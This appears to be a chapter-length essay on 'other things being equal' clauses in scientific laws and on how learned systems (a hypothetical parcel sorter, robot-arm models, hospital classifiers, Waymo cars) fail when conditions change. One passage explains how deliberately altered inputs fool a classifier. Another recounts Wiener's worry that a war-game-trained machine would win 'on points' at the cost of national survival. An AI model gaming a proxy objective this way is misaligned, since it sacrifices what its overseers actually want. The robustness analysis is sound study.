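Lange compares an empty clause to the excuses of a woman who claims she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March", and it soon becomes clear that she hasn't committed herself to anything. Lange thinks scientists' clauses are different because people trained in a field share an understanding of what counts as interference. Scientists also need to mention only the factors that are common and disruptive enough to matter for their purposes. Economists can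 leave out comet strikes, for example, because they are too rare, even though a catastrophic one would affect the price of wheat.

Earman and Roberts object that astrologers also claim a trained sense of when their rules apply. If experts never state their understanding, they can quietly change it to fit each new result. This objection is stronger against the sorter's maker than against metallurgists, who agree about hammers because they know how metal behaves. Engineers might agree just as readily that lamps affect the sorter and barcodes don't, and still be wrong.

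Lange's advice about what to leave out does apply here. The manual can omit a kind of label so rare that it hardly changes the error rate, unless parcels with that label contain something that must arrive.

Earman and colleagues also object that nobody can test a claim with an open clause. To test "the sorter gets 96% right if nothing interferes", someone has to predict 96% for a particular week, which requires the premise that nothing interfered that week. If they can check that premise, they can write the check into the guarantee and drop the open clause. Otherwise, any bad week could be due to interference, so no result can refute the guarantee.

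In defence of such laws, Harold Kincaid, who writes on the social sciences, suggests that they gain support if their predictions improve as conditions get closer to the ones they require. Earman and Roberts answer that one can't tell whether conditions are getting closer without knowing which conditions are required. They seem to be right. An engineer can watch the sorter's errors fall as the glare falls, but this supports only a guarantee about glare, and the open clause remains unspecified.

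Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey challenge the sceptics to say how economics or biology could explain anything if neither has any laws. Earman and colleagues reply that a sentence can be useful without stating a law. They suggest reading an oncologist's claim that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, as shorthand for many precise findings, such as the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers and the results of laboratory tests on cells.

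"Works under normal conditions" could likewise be shorthand for the test report, which lists the parcels, months and lamps involved and the score the system achieved. That reading is honest, and the buyer can look up the details, but the tests took place last spring and the buyer wants to know how the system will perform next winter.

### Asking for an independent cause

In 1995 Pietroski and Rey looked for a way between the list and the empty clause. They proposed that a law with an open clause is true and has content if it meets three conditions, which Earman and Roberts restate informally:

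1. The law concerns properties of a kind that can figure in laws.
2. Whenever the law fails, some factor explains the failure, and that factor also explains something else.
3. There is at least one actual case that the law helps to explain, or whose failure has an independent explanation of this kind.

Pietroski and Rey compare the clause to a cheque, because anyone who states the law promises to produce an independent cause for each exception. If that person can't produce one, the clause was worthless from the start.

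Suppose the sorter misroutes parcels one afternoon and the maker blames glare. If the light meter confirms the glare, or a worker on the belt had to shade her eyes to read the labels, then the glare explains more than the misrouted parcels, and the excuse stands. If the maker blames December and can't name anything else it explains, the excuse fails. The requirement would therefore stop a maker from blaming anything convenient. Pietroski's later *Other Things Being Equal* keeps this demand for real interfering factors. The requirement helps only after a failure, though, and the manager has to decide beforehand whether to switch the sorter on.

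The main objection is that the three conditions accept far too many claims. Earman and Roberts give the example of a supposed law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A glass marble doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, along with other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. Any other sphere that fails to conduct will have a similar explanation. The supposed law therefore meets the conditions, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Earman and colleagues raise the same objection using the claim that white substances are safe to eat.

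Like the sorter, a machine that puts every parcel on the Leeds lorry would pass. Its maker claims that, other things being equal, it sends each parcel to the right place. When a parcel for Bristol goes astray, he points out that the recipient lives in Bristol. Anyone can confirm this, and it also explains something besides the failure, such as where she votes. He has an equally good explanation for every other failure.

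According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proved more generally that Pietroski and Rey's conditions require little more than that every relevant event has a deterministic, independently identifiable cause. This requirement is too strong for processes that involve chance. It is also too weak, because it doesn't connect the two things that the law is supposed to connect. A sorter running on a computer will usually give the same answer to the same photograph, so its failures almost automatically have such causes.

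The missing requirement is relevance, meaning that the address on the parcel has to affect the lorry. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can add this requirement without already relying on the idea of a law. An engineer can at least test for relevance by changing the address label and checking whether the lorry behaves differently.

### Holding other things constant

Schurz also separates two kinds of "ceteris paribus" claim. An exclusive claim holds only if certain factors are absent. For example, "planets move in ellipses" requires that no significant force except the sun's pull acts on the planet. A comparative claim requires only that other things stay the same, whatever they are. "More alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" compares drivers who are otherwise alike, even if their cars have faults. Some claims are both, such as the law about demand and prices, which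 holds only if supply stays constant and the government doesn't fix the price.

The sorter's guarantee is exclusive, but comparative claims are much easier to test, because random assignment balances even the factors nobody has listed. The engineers could take 2,000 parcels, toss a coin for each, and stick glossy film over the label if the coin lands heads. Apart from chance differences, the two groups will match in cardboard, handwriting, courier and everything else except the film. If the sorter misroutes 4% of the plain parcels and 60% of the filmed ones, the film caused the extra errors.

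The experiment doesn't prove that glare is the cause, since the film might also have blurred the barcode. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar problem in education, where a new teaching method may beat an old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Strictly, the result applies only to the kind of parcels the engineers sampled.

The same approach can test for relevance. A tester changes only the postcode on a parcel and checks whether the parcel goes to a different lorry. The machine that sends everything to Leeds fails this test, and so does a sorter that has learned to sort by barcode. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock base an account of scientific generalisations on this idea. They ask whether a generalisation still holds when something changes one variable without changing any that don't depend on it.

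This is a better answer to the sceptics than the cheque, because a comparative claim has a definite test and doesn't need a complete list. But it still doesn't justify the guarantee. Experiments on film, lamps and tape can show how each affects the sorter, but no number of them can show that nothing else does.

### Shielding the machine

A depot can also keep disturbances out without naming them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Where do laws of nature come from?* that regular behaviour comes from what she calls nomological machines. Such a machine is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities, that behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly in the right sort of stable environment. Her examples include the planetary system and an ordinary battery. The regularity lasts only while the machine is shielded from interference, and "imperfectly shielded machines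 give rise to shaky regularities".

A hood over the conveyor belt is a shield in this sense. It keeps out stray light from every source, including sunlight, headlights and camera flashes, so nobody has to list them. In the same way, the astronomer can refer to the "total force" without listing each source of force.

To decide where to put the hood, someone still has to know which disturbances matter. Cartwright describes machines for which this can be worked out from the known capacities of their parts. The engineers know the capacities of the belt and the camera, but not those of the trained network. The depot also can't shield the sorter from the labels, because the sorter has to read them, and a lot of trouble may come from what is printed on them.

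Cartwright thinks that even the laws of fundamental physics hold only when a system is shielded from interference. Earman and Roberts disagree, noting that physicists state Einstein's law of gravitation without a clause ruling out interference. But they agree with her that economists can't describe the shielding of an economy in purely economic terms. Whoever is right about physics, a parcel sorter's guarantee needs such a clause because the sorter is so far from fundamental physics.

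### Usual conditions and needed conditions

People use "normal" for what usually happens and also for what a mechanism needs in order to work, which may rarely happen. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory of biological function on the second meaning, which she marked with a capital N. For example, most sperm cells never reach an egg, but reaching one is still a Normal condition for a sperm cell to do its job, because it helps explain how earlier sperm cells did theirs and so passed on their design.

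Schurz takes the other view of scientific laws, reading "normally, *A*s are *B*s" as a claim that an *A* is very probably a *B*. On that reading, a law can't depend on conditions that never occur, but some exclusive laws seem to. Peter Lipton points out in *All Else Being Equal* (1999) that no planet actually moves in an ellipse, because the other planets always pull it slightly off course.

A solar eclipse is extremely unusual at the depot and does no harm if the sorter has its own lamps. Late-afternoon sun through the loading door, however, may fall on the belt every clear day and spoil the readings for twenty minutes. An inspector looking for unusual events would report the eclipse and miss the daily sunlight.

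However, the guarantee may already account for the sun. If sunlight came through the door while the engineers were taking their spring photographs, it probably caused some of the 200 errors in the test, so the 96% reflects it. If a wall shaded the door until somebody knocked it down in June, the test didn't cover sunlight at all. When a guarantee includes a rate, a condition is therefore "usual" only if it is about as common as it was in the test.

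Millikan's meaning also applies to a learned system if training takes the place of natural selection. The sorter's Normal conditions are then whatever explains why its rule scored well in training. If the rule reads the barcode, one of these conditions is that the barcode matches the postcode. The engineers wanted a machine that reads postcodes, so they would not have thought to include this condition.

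### Presuming that conditions are normal

The manager reasonably presumes that things are normal until something suggests otherwise, so she doesn't look for spiders' webs before switching on the sorter. Ortner and Leitgeb remark in *Mechanizing Induction* that classical logic has no convenient way to express claims that hold in the normal case. Extra information never removes a conclusion there, so if a Leeds label implies the Leeds lorry, a Leeds label covered in glare implies it too.

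John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the underlying difficulty the qualification problem. Even a simple rule about the everyday world has more preconditions than anyone can write down. A rowing boat will get you across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if they are unbroken and fit each other, if the boat doesn't leak, and so on. To solve this, McCarthy put a single condition, "and nothing is abnormal", into the rule and listed the known abnormalities separately. The reasoner then assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow.

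In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter turned this kind of presumption into a rule of inference called a default rule. For the parcel sorter it could be

*LeedsLabel(x) : ToLeeds(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) / ToLeeds(x)*

The part before the colon is what the manager has to know, namely that parcel *x* has a Leeds label. The part between the colon and the slash only has to be consistent with what she knows. Here it is that the parcel will go to Leeds and is not abnormal (*Ab*). The part after the slash is her conclusion. The engineers add one fact about abnormality:

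*Glare(x) → Ab(x)*

Parcel 17 arrives with a Leeds label. Nothing the manager knows makes it abnormal, so she concludes that it will go to Leeds. Then a worker tells her there is glare on the label. This implies that parcel 17 is abnormal, so the middle part of the rule is no longer consistent with what she knows, and she withdraws her conclusion. She doesn't conclude that the parcel will go to the wrong place, because the sorter may still read the label correctly despite the glare.

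The manager no longer has to prove that conditions are normal, which she could never do, but her ignorance now counts as evidence that they are. Without a light meter, she will go on applying the rule in blinding glare. If nobody has written down that a web on the lens makes a parcel abnormal, the rule will still give "Leeds" even if she is looking at the web. McCarthy and Reiter gave her a way to reason from an incomplete list of abnormalities, but somebody still has to add to it.

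Datteri and colleagues propose treating what a machine has learned similarly. In their account, a learned answer follows by deduction from the training examples, the new case and the learner's bias (the assumptions built into its method). For ID3, which builds decision trees, the bias includes a preference for short trees. If the answer turns out to be wrong, either the bias or the choice of examples must be given up. ID3 can't make that correction itself. A fully autonomous learner would treat its assumptions as defaults and retract them when they conflict with experience.

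To make this exact, Datteri and colleagues use a definition from the logician David Makinson. Call the background assumptions *K* and the facts of the case Δ. Take every subset of *K* that is consistent with Δ and that would become inconsistent with it if one added any other member of *K*. A conclusion follows by default if it follows, by ordinary logic, from Δ together with each of these subsets. For parcel 17, let *K* contain three assumptions:

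- **Machine:** the sorter is as it was when it passed the test.
- **Light:** there is no glare on the label.
- **Rule:** if Machine and Light are true and the label is for Leeds, the parcel goes to Leeds.

If Δ contains only the Leeds label, all three assumptions are consistent with it, and it follows that the parcel goes to Leeds. If Δ also contains a report of glare, we have to drop the assumption Light. We keep Machine and Rule, but it no longer follows that the parcel goes to Leeds.

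Now suppose the manager hears nothing about glare and learns only that parcel 17 went to Bristol. The three assumptions can't all be true, but any two of them can, and each pair implies that the third is false. Under the definition, then, exactly one assumption is false, but the definition doesn't settle which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, because a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions without singling one out. The manager has to check the cable, the label and the rule.

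Default reasoning doesn't work well with a guarantee stated as a rate. Suppose that *K* contains, for each of the day's 10,000 parcels, the assumption that it will go to the right place. The manager expects about 400 errors, so she also knows that at least one parcel will go wrong. If she adds this to Δ, each maximal subset of *K* consistent with Δ leaves out the assumption about one parcel, and every parcel's assumption is missing from some subset. She can then no longer conclude that any particular parcel will go to the right place. Defaults can therefore help her decide when to stop trusting an assumption, but she needs probabilities to say how often the sorter will be right.

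Datteri and colleagues emphasise that all this reasoning is deductive, so a learning machine needs no special principle of induction. Even if they are right, the deduction gives its conclusions only the support that the assumptions already have. They also do not specify the "heuristics" for finding new assumptions after the learner has given up the old ones.

### Testing one factor at a time

An incomplete *F* is still useful to the depot. The engineers can test each factor, as they did with the glossy film, and fit a hood or change the lamps if the result is bad. When the sorter has a bad week, the manager can look for particular causes that she can act on, such as glare on the afternoon shift, whereas knowing only that conditions were abnormal wouldn't help her much.

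Each factor needs a threshold, which the experiments alone don't determine. Suppose that the sorter's error rate is 4% with no glare, 5% when glare covers 2% of the label, 9% when it covers 5%, and 30% when it covers 10%. The error rate rises steadily, with no obvious place to set a threshold. How much glare counts as perturbing therefore depends on how many misrouted parcels the depot will accept. The depot also has to consider the factors together. If ten factors each add one percentage point while staying just below their thresholds, and the effects add up, the error rate is 14% even though every item on the inspector's list passes.

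The combined effect of several factors is often not the sum of their separate effects. Clear tape over the postcode might raise the error rate to 5%, and dim lamps might also raise it to 5%. Together they might raise it to 40%, because the sorter can read through tape only in good light. Tested separately, both factors would seem nearly harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causes usually interact in this way in even moderately complex systems.

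With 20 factors, each either present or absent, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 combinations in all. If each test takes 1,000 parcels and the depot handles 10,000 a day, testing the 20 factors singly takes two days and testing the pairs takes 19. Testing every combination would take about 287 years. Statistical designs that vary many factors at once need far fewer parcels, but usually because they assume that complicated combinations don't matter. In practice engineers have to guess which factors and combinations are worth testing, and their best guide is what has disrupted similar systems before.

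## What perturbs a learned system, and by how much?

Problems with similar systems are an imperfect guide to what will disturb a new one, because equally accurate sorters may rely on different features, as the copies that read the postcode and the barcode did. Another copy might find the label partly by its contrast with the black conveyor belt, and would make more mistakes once the depot fitted a pale grey one. The depot's engineers would have had no reason to list the belt's colour, since people sort parcels without noticing it.

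In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured differences of this kind in simulated robot arms. They tested ten vision-language-action models, networks that move an arm based on camera images and a written instruction. New textures on the table and walls lowered WorldVLA's success rate by 65 percentage points, but lowered that of a version of OpenVLA-OFT by less than 3. Wallpaper makes no difference to a person putting a bowl on a plate, so an engineer can't tell from the task whether it belongs on the list.

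A model can also do well on several such tests and fail badly on another. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the success rate of a robot model called w²VLA fell by 1.6 points when the lighting changed, 1.1 when the background changed and 0.5 when the images were noisy. When the camera moved, it fell by 78.8 points, to below 10%.

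Researchers call a feature a "shortcut" if it predicts the right answer in training but isn't part of the task. The barcode that always matched the postcode in spring and the blue corner that happened to mean Leeds are both shortcuts. Shortcuts come from coincidences in the training examples, so even careful thought about the task won't reveal them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of cases the system handles in use. Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds. Here *x* is the photograph of a parcel and *y* is the correct lorry for it.

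With **changed inputs**, the mix of photographs, *P(x)*, changes while the right lorry for any given photograph, *P(y|x)*, stays the same. The glossy labels are an example.

**Class frequencies can change.** The share of parcels going to each destination, *P(y)*, changes, but the parcels for each destination look the same as before, so none looks unusual on its own. Suppose that smudged labels on 100 parcels a week show only "Le". In spring, 90 of these were for Leeds and 10 for Leicester, so the sorter learned to send them all to Leeds and got 10% wrong. Then a retailer opens a warehouse in Leicester, and parcels for the city increase ninefold. There are now 90 smudged parcels for each city, and the same rule gets half of them wrong.

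**The relation between input and answer**, *P(y|x)*, can itself change, as it did when the York parcels moved to the Leeds lorry. This kind of change adds to *λ* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

The categories overlap, and real changes often bring several kinds at once. The extra Leicester parcels also change the mix of photographs and what a smudged "Le" probably means. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, mentions differences in scanners and laboratory tests, in how common a disease is, and in how doctors treat and record it. Such differences can be large. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* reports on children treated for suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals. In Regensburg, 38% of the patients had signs of peritonitis, against 64% in Düsseldorf. Ultrasound showed the appendix in 64.5% of the Regensburg children and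 only 24.3% of the Düsseldorf ones. A model moved from Regensburg to Düsseldorf would therefore be used on sicker children, with less ultrasound information.

Medicine also offers an unusually clear example of a changed relation. Doctors define sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in several ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one model on the same patient records under more than one definition, so only the correct answers changed. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.89 under the definition used in its training and lower under the others.

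### Robot arms in changed surroundings

Fei and colleagues started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The best models succeed at more than 95% of them. The researchers changed one factor at a time: the position of the outside camera, the starting pose of the arm, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the noise in the images, or the layout of the objects. The finished benchmark has 10,030 variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol is to train a model only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then test it once on each variant.

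These are the success rates, in per cent, of five of the ten models in the first round of tests:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
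| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. Their table shows a fall this large for some models and some factors. Six of the ten models started above 94%. Three of these fell below 30% on at least one factor, nearly always the camera or the starting pose, and the other three stayed above 30% on all seven. Averaged over all ten models, scores fell by 62 points when the camera moved, 60 when the starting pose changed, and 23 when the background changed.

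The word "modest" also understates some of the changes. The researchers tilted the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but they also moved it to as much as twice its original distance and swung it around the scene within cones of up to 75 degrees.

The figures for π0 deserve some caution because two measurements of nominally the same model differ widely. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares the model's published results on the finished benchmark with those of a rerun. With a moved camera, π0 scored 13.8% in the published results and 61.0% in the rerun. With a changed starting pose, it scored 6.0% and 40.8%. The 47-point gap for the moved camera is bigger than most of the effects in the table. The rerun still shows a loss of 30 points when the camera moves, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

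*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) offers a plausible reason why changes to the camera and the starting pose matter so much. Both change which movement is correct for a given picture. After such a change, a cup on the left of the picture may require a movement to the right. New wallpaper changes the picture but not the correct movement.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because it moves with the hand. When the outside camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 78.5 points, and the version with one lost 37.4. To see how much the wrist camera contributed, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's pictures with black frames. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. When they blacked out the pictures from both cameras, success fell to almost zero.

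The most instructive result is that the models seemed to make little use of their instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered scores by 25 points on average, less than any other change except new backgrounds. This relatively small drop doesn't show that the models understood the instructions, because OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks even when the researchers gave it no instruction at all. When they told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm often went for the soup anyway. In training, the scene alone was presumably enough to identify the task, so a model could score well without using the instruction. *APT* (2026) also reports 0% success for π0 and OpenVLA in tests where the words mattered.

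Fei and colleagues found a similar shortcut for position. Several models performed well when extra objects cluttered the table but much worse when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

The researchers also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each combination. If two changes don't interact, their effects should multiply. For example, if dim light leaves a robot with 80% of its usual successes, and so does a noisy camera, the two together should leave it with 64%. Fei and colleagues measured the interaction as a covariance among the successful trials, which is negative exactly when a pair does worse than multiplication predicts. It was consistently negative. The invented sorter that reads through tape only in good light therefore has real counterparts, and testing changes one at a time makes a system look more robust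 than it is.

### Medical models in another hospital

Moving a camera in a simulator is an artificial change to a system's environment. A real change occurs when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere, even though the software often stays the same.

*NeuroPlast* reports tests of two image classifiers on pictures from other places, without retraining. One had learned to recognise skin conditions from a Viennese collection. On pictures from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it caught, already poor at 45.2% in Vienna, fell to 18.6%.

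The other classifier had learned to recognise pneumonia from the chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On X-rays from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it also reported pneumonia in about 40% of the healthy patients. Its AUROC was still 0.949, which means it scored a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one about 95% of the time. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the cut-off score above which it reported pneumonia, which suited the Guangzhou X-rays but was too low for the new ones.

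The same problem affects a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across institutions. To catch 60% of cases, one institution would have needed an alarm threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or have far too many alarms. Measuring how much a new hospital perturbs the model therefore takes at least two measures, one of how well the model ranks patients and one of how well a fixed alarm threshold works.

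Some models lose little performance on data from a new site. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* describes a brain-bleed detector that kept an AUROC of 0.960 on scans from an emergency unit in Iraq, where the patients were mostly younger than those in its training data. But *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found that every model it tested did worse on outside data, with an average AUROC drop of 0.12. Even careful standardisation may not remove the difference. In *Prognostic prediction of dengue hemorrhagic fever in pediatric patients*, two Thai hospitals followed the same protocols for care and data collection, yet each hospital's own models still did better on its patients than the other hospital's models did.

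Nobody knows the typical performance loss, because most researchers don't measure it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data. It also suggests that groups with stronger models may be more eager to run such tests. If so, the published losses are probably smaller than a buyer should expect.

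### Harmless rewording, and whether broad training helps

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, compared a narrowly trained robot model, ACT, with a broadly trained one, π0.5, on 28 simulated tasks. ACT learned only from 100 demonstrations of each task. π0.5 also received 100 demonstrations of each task, but had already trained on a large amount of material from the web and from other robots. The researchers measured their success over 200 attempts under each of 19 changes.

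In one test, Morgan and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. On one-arm tasks, this cut π0.5's success rate by 19%. On two-arm tasks, they report a fall of 24% in one place and 64% in another, so the size of that loss is unclear. ACT lost less than 1%, but it also lost almost nothing when they replaced its instructions with random English words, and they suspect that it ignores the text. Rewording can't affect a system that ignores its instructions, so a perfect score on this test may be a sign of a problem.

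w²VLA gets the same stability in a better way. A separate planner reads the instruction and passes on its own version, so the part that moves the arm never receives the user's wording. Rewording the instruction did not reduce the model's performance. Like the hood over the conveyor belt, the planner keeps out variations without anyone having to list them.

The comparison between π0.5 and ACT reverses for visual changes. Changes in colour, texture, lighting, camera position and similar factors reduced ACT's success rate by about 29% on average and π0.5's by only 8 to 10%. Many researchers would conclude that the systems that fail so badly were trained on too narrow a range of conditions, and that broader training would make most of today's perturbing factors normal conditions.

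Training in more varied conditions seems to make a model less sensitive to perturbation. In the LIBERO-Plus results that *ΔWAM* compiles, π0.5 falls from 96.9% to 85.7%, a much smaller loss than those of most earlier models. Fei and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving a version of OpenVLA-OFT more than 20,000 extra demonstrations in varied conditions. Its overall score on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera, which had been one of the most damaging perturbations, rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

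The same experiment also shows the limits of retraining. When the starting pose changed, retraining improved performance only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same procedure generated the varied scenes for both the extra demonstrations and the test, so the result concerns factors the engineers had already identified.

A smaller drop in performance when conditions change doesn't always mean a better robot. In *Colosseum V2*, under unchanged conditions, π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% of one-arm attempts and 12.6% of two-arm attempts, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. A buyer who expects mostly normal conditions might reasonably choose ACT.

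The stability of π0.5 on one benchmark does not carry over to the next. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a set of two-armed tasks with the same seven kinds of change, *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 succeeded 78.4% of the time in the original setting and 58.6% under the changes, but only 27.6% with changed starting poses. On a real robot that had to move cooking ingredients, its average progress score was 0.73 under standard conditions and 0.10 under either green light or a new background. These real-robot scores are each based on three attempts and come from researchers promoting a rival method. Still, they suggest that a model that does well with new backgrounds in a simulator may not do so on a real robot.

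A model's design matters as well as the breadth of its training. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two robot models that use the same pretrained video network and do about equally well on ordinary LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Plus one scored 78.3% and the other 51.5%. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that a competing model, without its very large pretraining corpus, scored 10.3 points lower than Flex-π. Flex-π's own corpus was a small fraction of that size, so design evidently makes up for some missing data.

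Broad training reduces the losses, often by a lot. But it also makes the system's remaining weak points harder for the buyer to guess, because the obvious changes no longer reveal them.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's self-driving cars have about as much varied experience as any learned system that moves. By December 2025 they had covered more than 100 million miles without a driver. On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at dark lights or in the middle of crossings, with other drivers steering round them.

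These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats such a light as a four-way stop, though a car may occasionally ask for confirmation before it crosses. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo suspended the service and told the cars to pull over.

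A procedure that works in a small power cut can fail in a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo can answer 20 requests a minute from its cars. If 5 arrive each minute, every car gets its answer almost at once. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes. No junction is harder to cross than it was in the small power cut. An engineer who tested the car at one dark light, or at fifty one after another, would not have seen the problem.

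This is the company's own account, and it leaves out how many cars got stuck and for how long. Waymo says it is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively, and revising the confirmation procedure to suit the fleet's current size. The fleet's growth was one of the combined factors, and it happened gradually as a result of the company's success.

### Environments that react

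The stalled cars made the traffic worse, which changed the operating conditions for the other cars. The perturbing factors described so far have come from outside, like the weather. But the people around a system also respond to it, sometimes to make it fail.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a learned system gets it wrong. A simplified sorter shows how such small changes can have large effects. Suppose it chooses between Leeds and Bristol by multiplying the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means Leeds. Each weight is either +0.00001 or −0.00001, and one Leeds parcel scores +5.

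If someone randomly brightens or darkens every pixel by one level, most of the effects cancel. The total typically moves by about 0.01, and the parcel still goes to Leeds. Someone who knows the weights can instead darken each pixel that has a positive weight by one level and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by one level. Every change then lowers the total, which falls by 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10, about a thousand times the typical effect of the random change. The total is now −5, so the parcel goes to Bristol. On a scale of 256 levels, nobody would see the difference between the two altered pictures.

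Real networks don't just add up pixels, but for small changes many of them behave roughly as if they did. Tests with random noise, like those in LIBERO-Plus, are therefore very little help in predicting the effect of deliberate interference. Some methods can prove that no change below a stated size will alter the answer for a given picture, which random testing can't do. A customer of the depot can choose what to print on his boxes, even though he can't adjust the camera's pixels directly. If some pattern gets parcels onto the express lorry at the ordinary rate, he has a reason to look for it.

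People can also upset a system without wishing it any harm. In performative prediction, the model's own predictions change the data it will meet. Suppose that the depot's customers wait 40 minutes on Friday evenings. The depot trains a model on a year of these waits and posts its prediction at the gate. Some customers see the sign and come back another day. Say that each minute on the sign takes half a minute off the real wait:

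*real wait = 40 − 0.5 × posted wait*

On the first Friday the sign shows 40 minutes and customers wait 20. The model fitted the old records perfectly, but its prediction is now 20 minutes too high. The depot retrains it on the latest Friday, posts 20, and people wait 30. It retrains again, posts 30, and they wait 25. After a few more rounds the sign settles near 26.7 minutes, the only prediction that is still accurate after people read it.

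Whether the predictions settle depends on how strongly people react. If each posted minute takes *b* minutes off the wait, the stable prediction is 40/(1 + *b*), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by *b*. With *b* = 0.5, the distance halves every week. With *b* = 1, the posted wait alternates forever between 40 minutes and zero, and the real wait is zero when the posted wait is 40 minutes and 40 minutes when it is zero. If *b* is above 1, the swings grow until the gate is deserted one week and crowded the next.

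No amount of testing on the old records would have helped, because they came from a depot without a sign. Deploying the model made *Q*, the source of cases in use, differ from *P*, the source of cases in testing.

Wiener was worried about an environment that is both hostile and responsive. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war, an early version of today's concern about autonomous weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the techniques of war would change so much in the meantime that the early examples would no longer apply. Its designers would therefore have to train it on war games, as staff officers train. Wiener argued that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins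 "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, even national survival.

Two separate faults are possible here. The enemy may behave differently from the opponent in the game, which is distribution shift. The game may also award points for the wrong things, which is a wrongly specified task and would be just as dangerous even if the game imitated the enemy perfectly.

Simulators have improved enormously since 1960, and in easy cases the first fault may now be manageable. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their simulated tasks with a real arm, under seven conditions. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones. The relative losses agreed better, with an average difference of 12 percentage points. That is close enough to help decide which changes to worry about. But the test covered only one model and a few objects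 on a table, and those objects don't adapt to the robot as an opponent would. Wiener pointed out that commanders such as Nelson won by exploiting the known habits of their opponents. A machine that has learned an enemy's habits from past battles can do the same until the enemy works out what the machine has learned.

Wiener had tried to predict an enemy himself. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, he offered his services to the American war effort, and over the next few years worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with Najafi, includes the historian Peter Galison's description of the device. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner had to aim ahead of it, and a straight-line projection would miss if the pilot swerved. Wiener's predictor followed the aircraft by radar and projected its path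 from the statistics of its movements over the last several tens of seconds.

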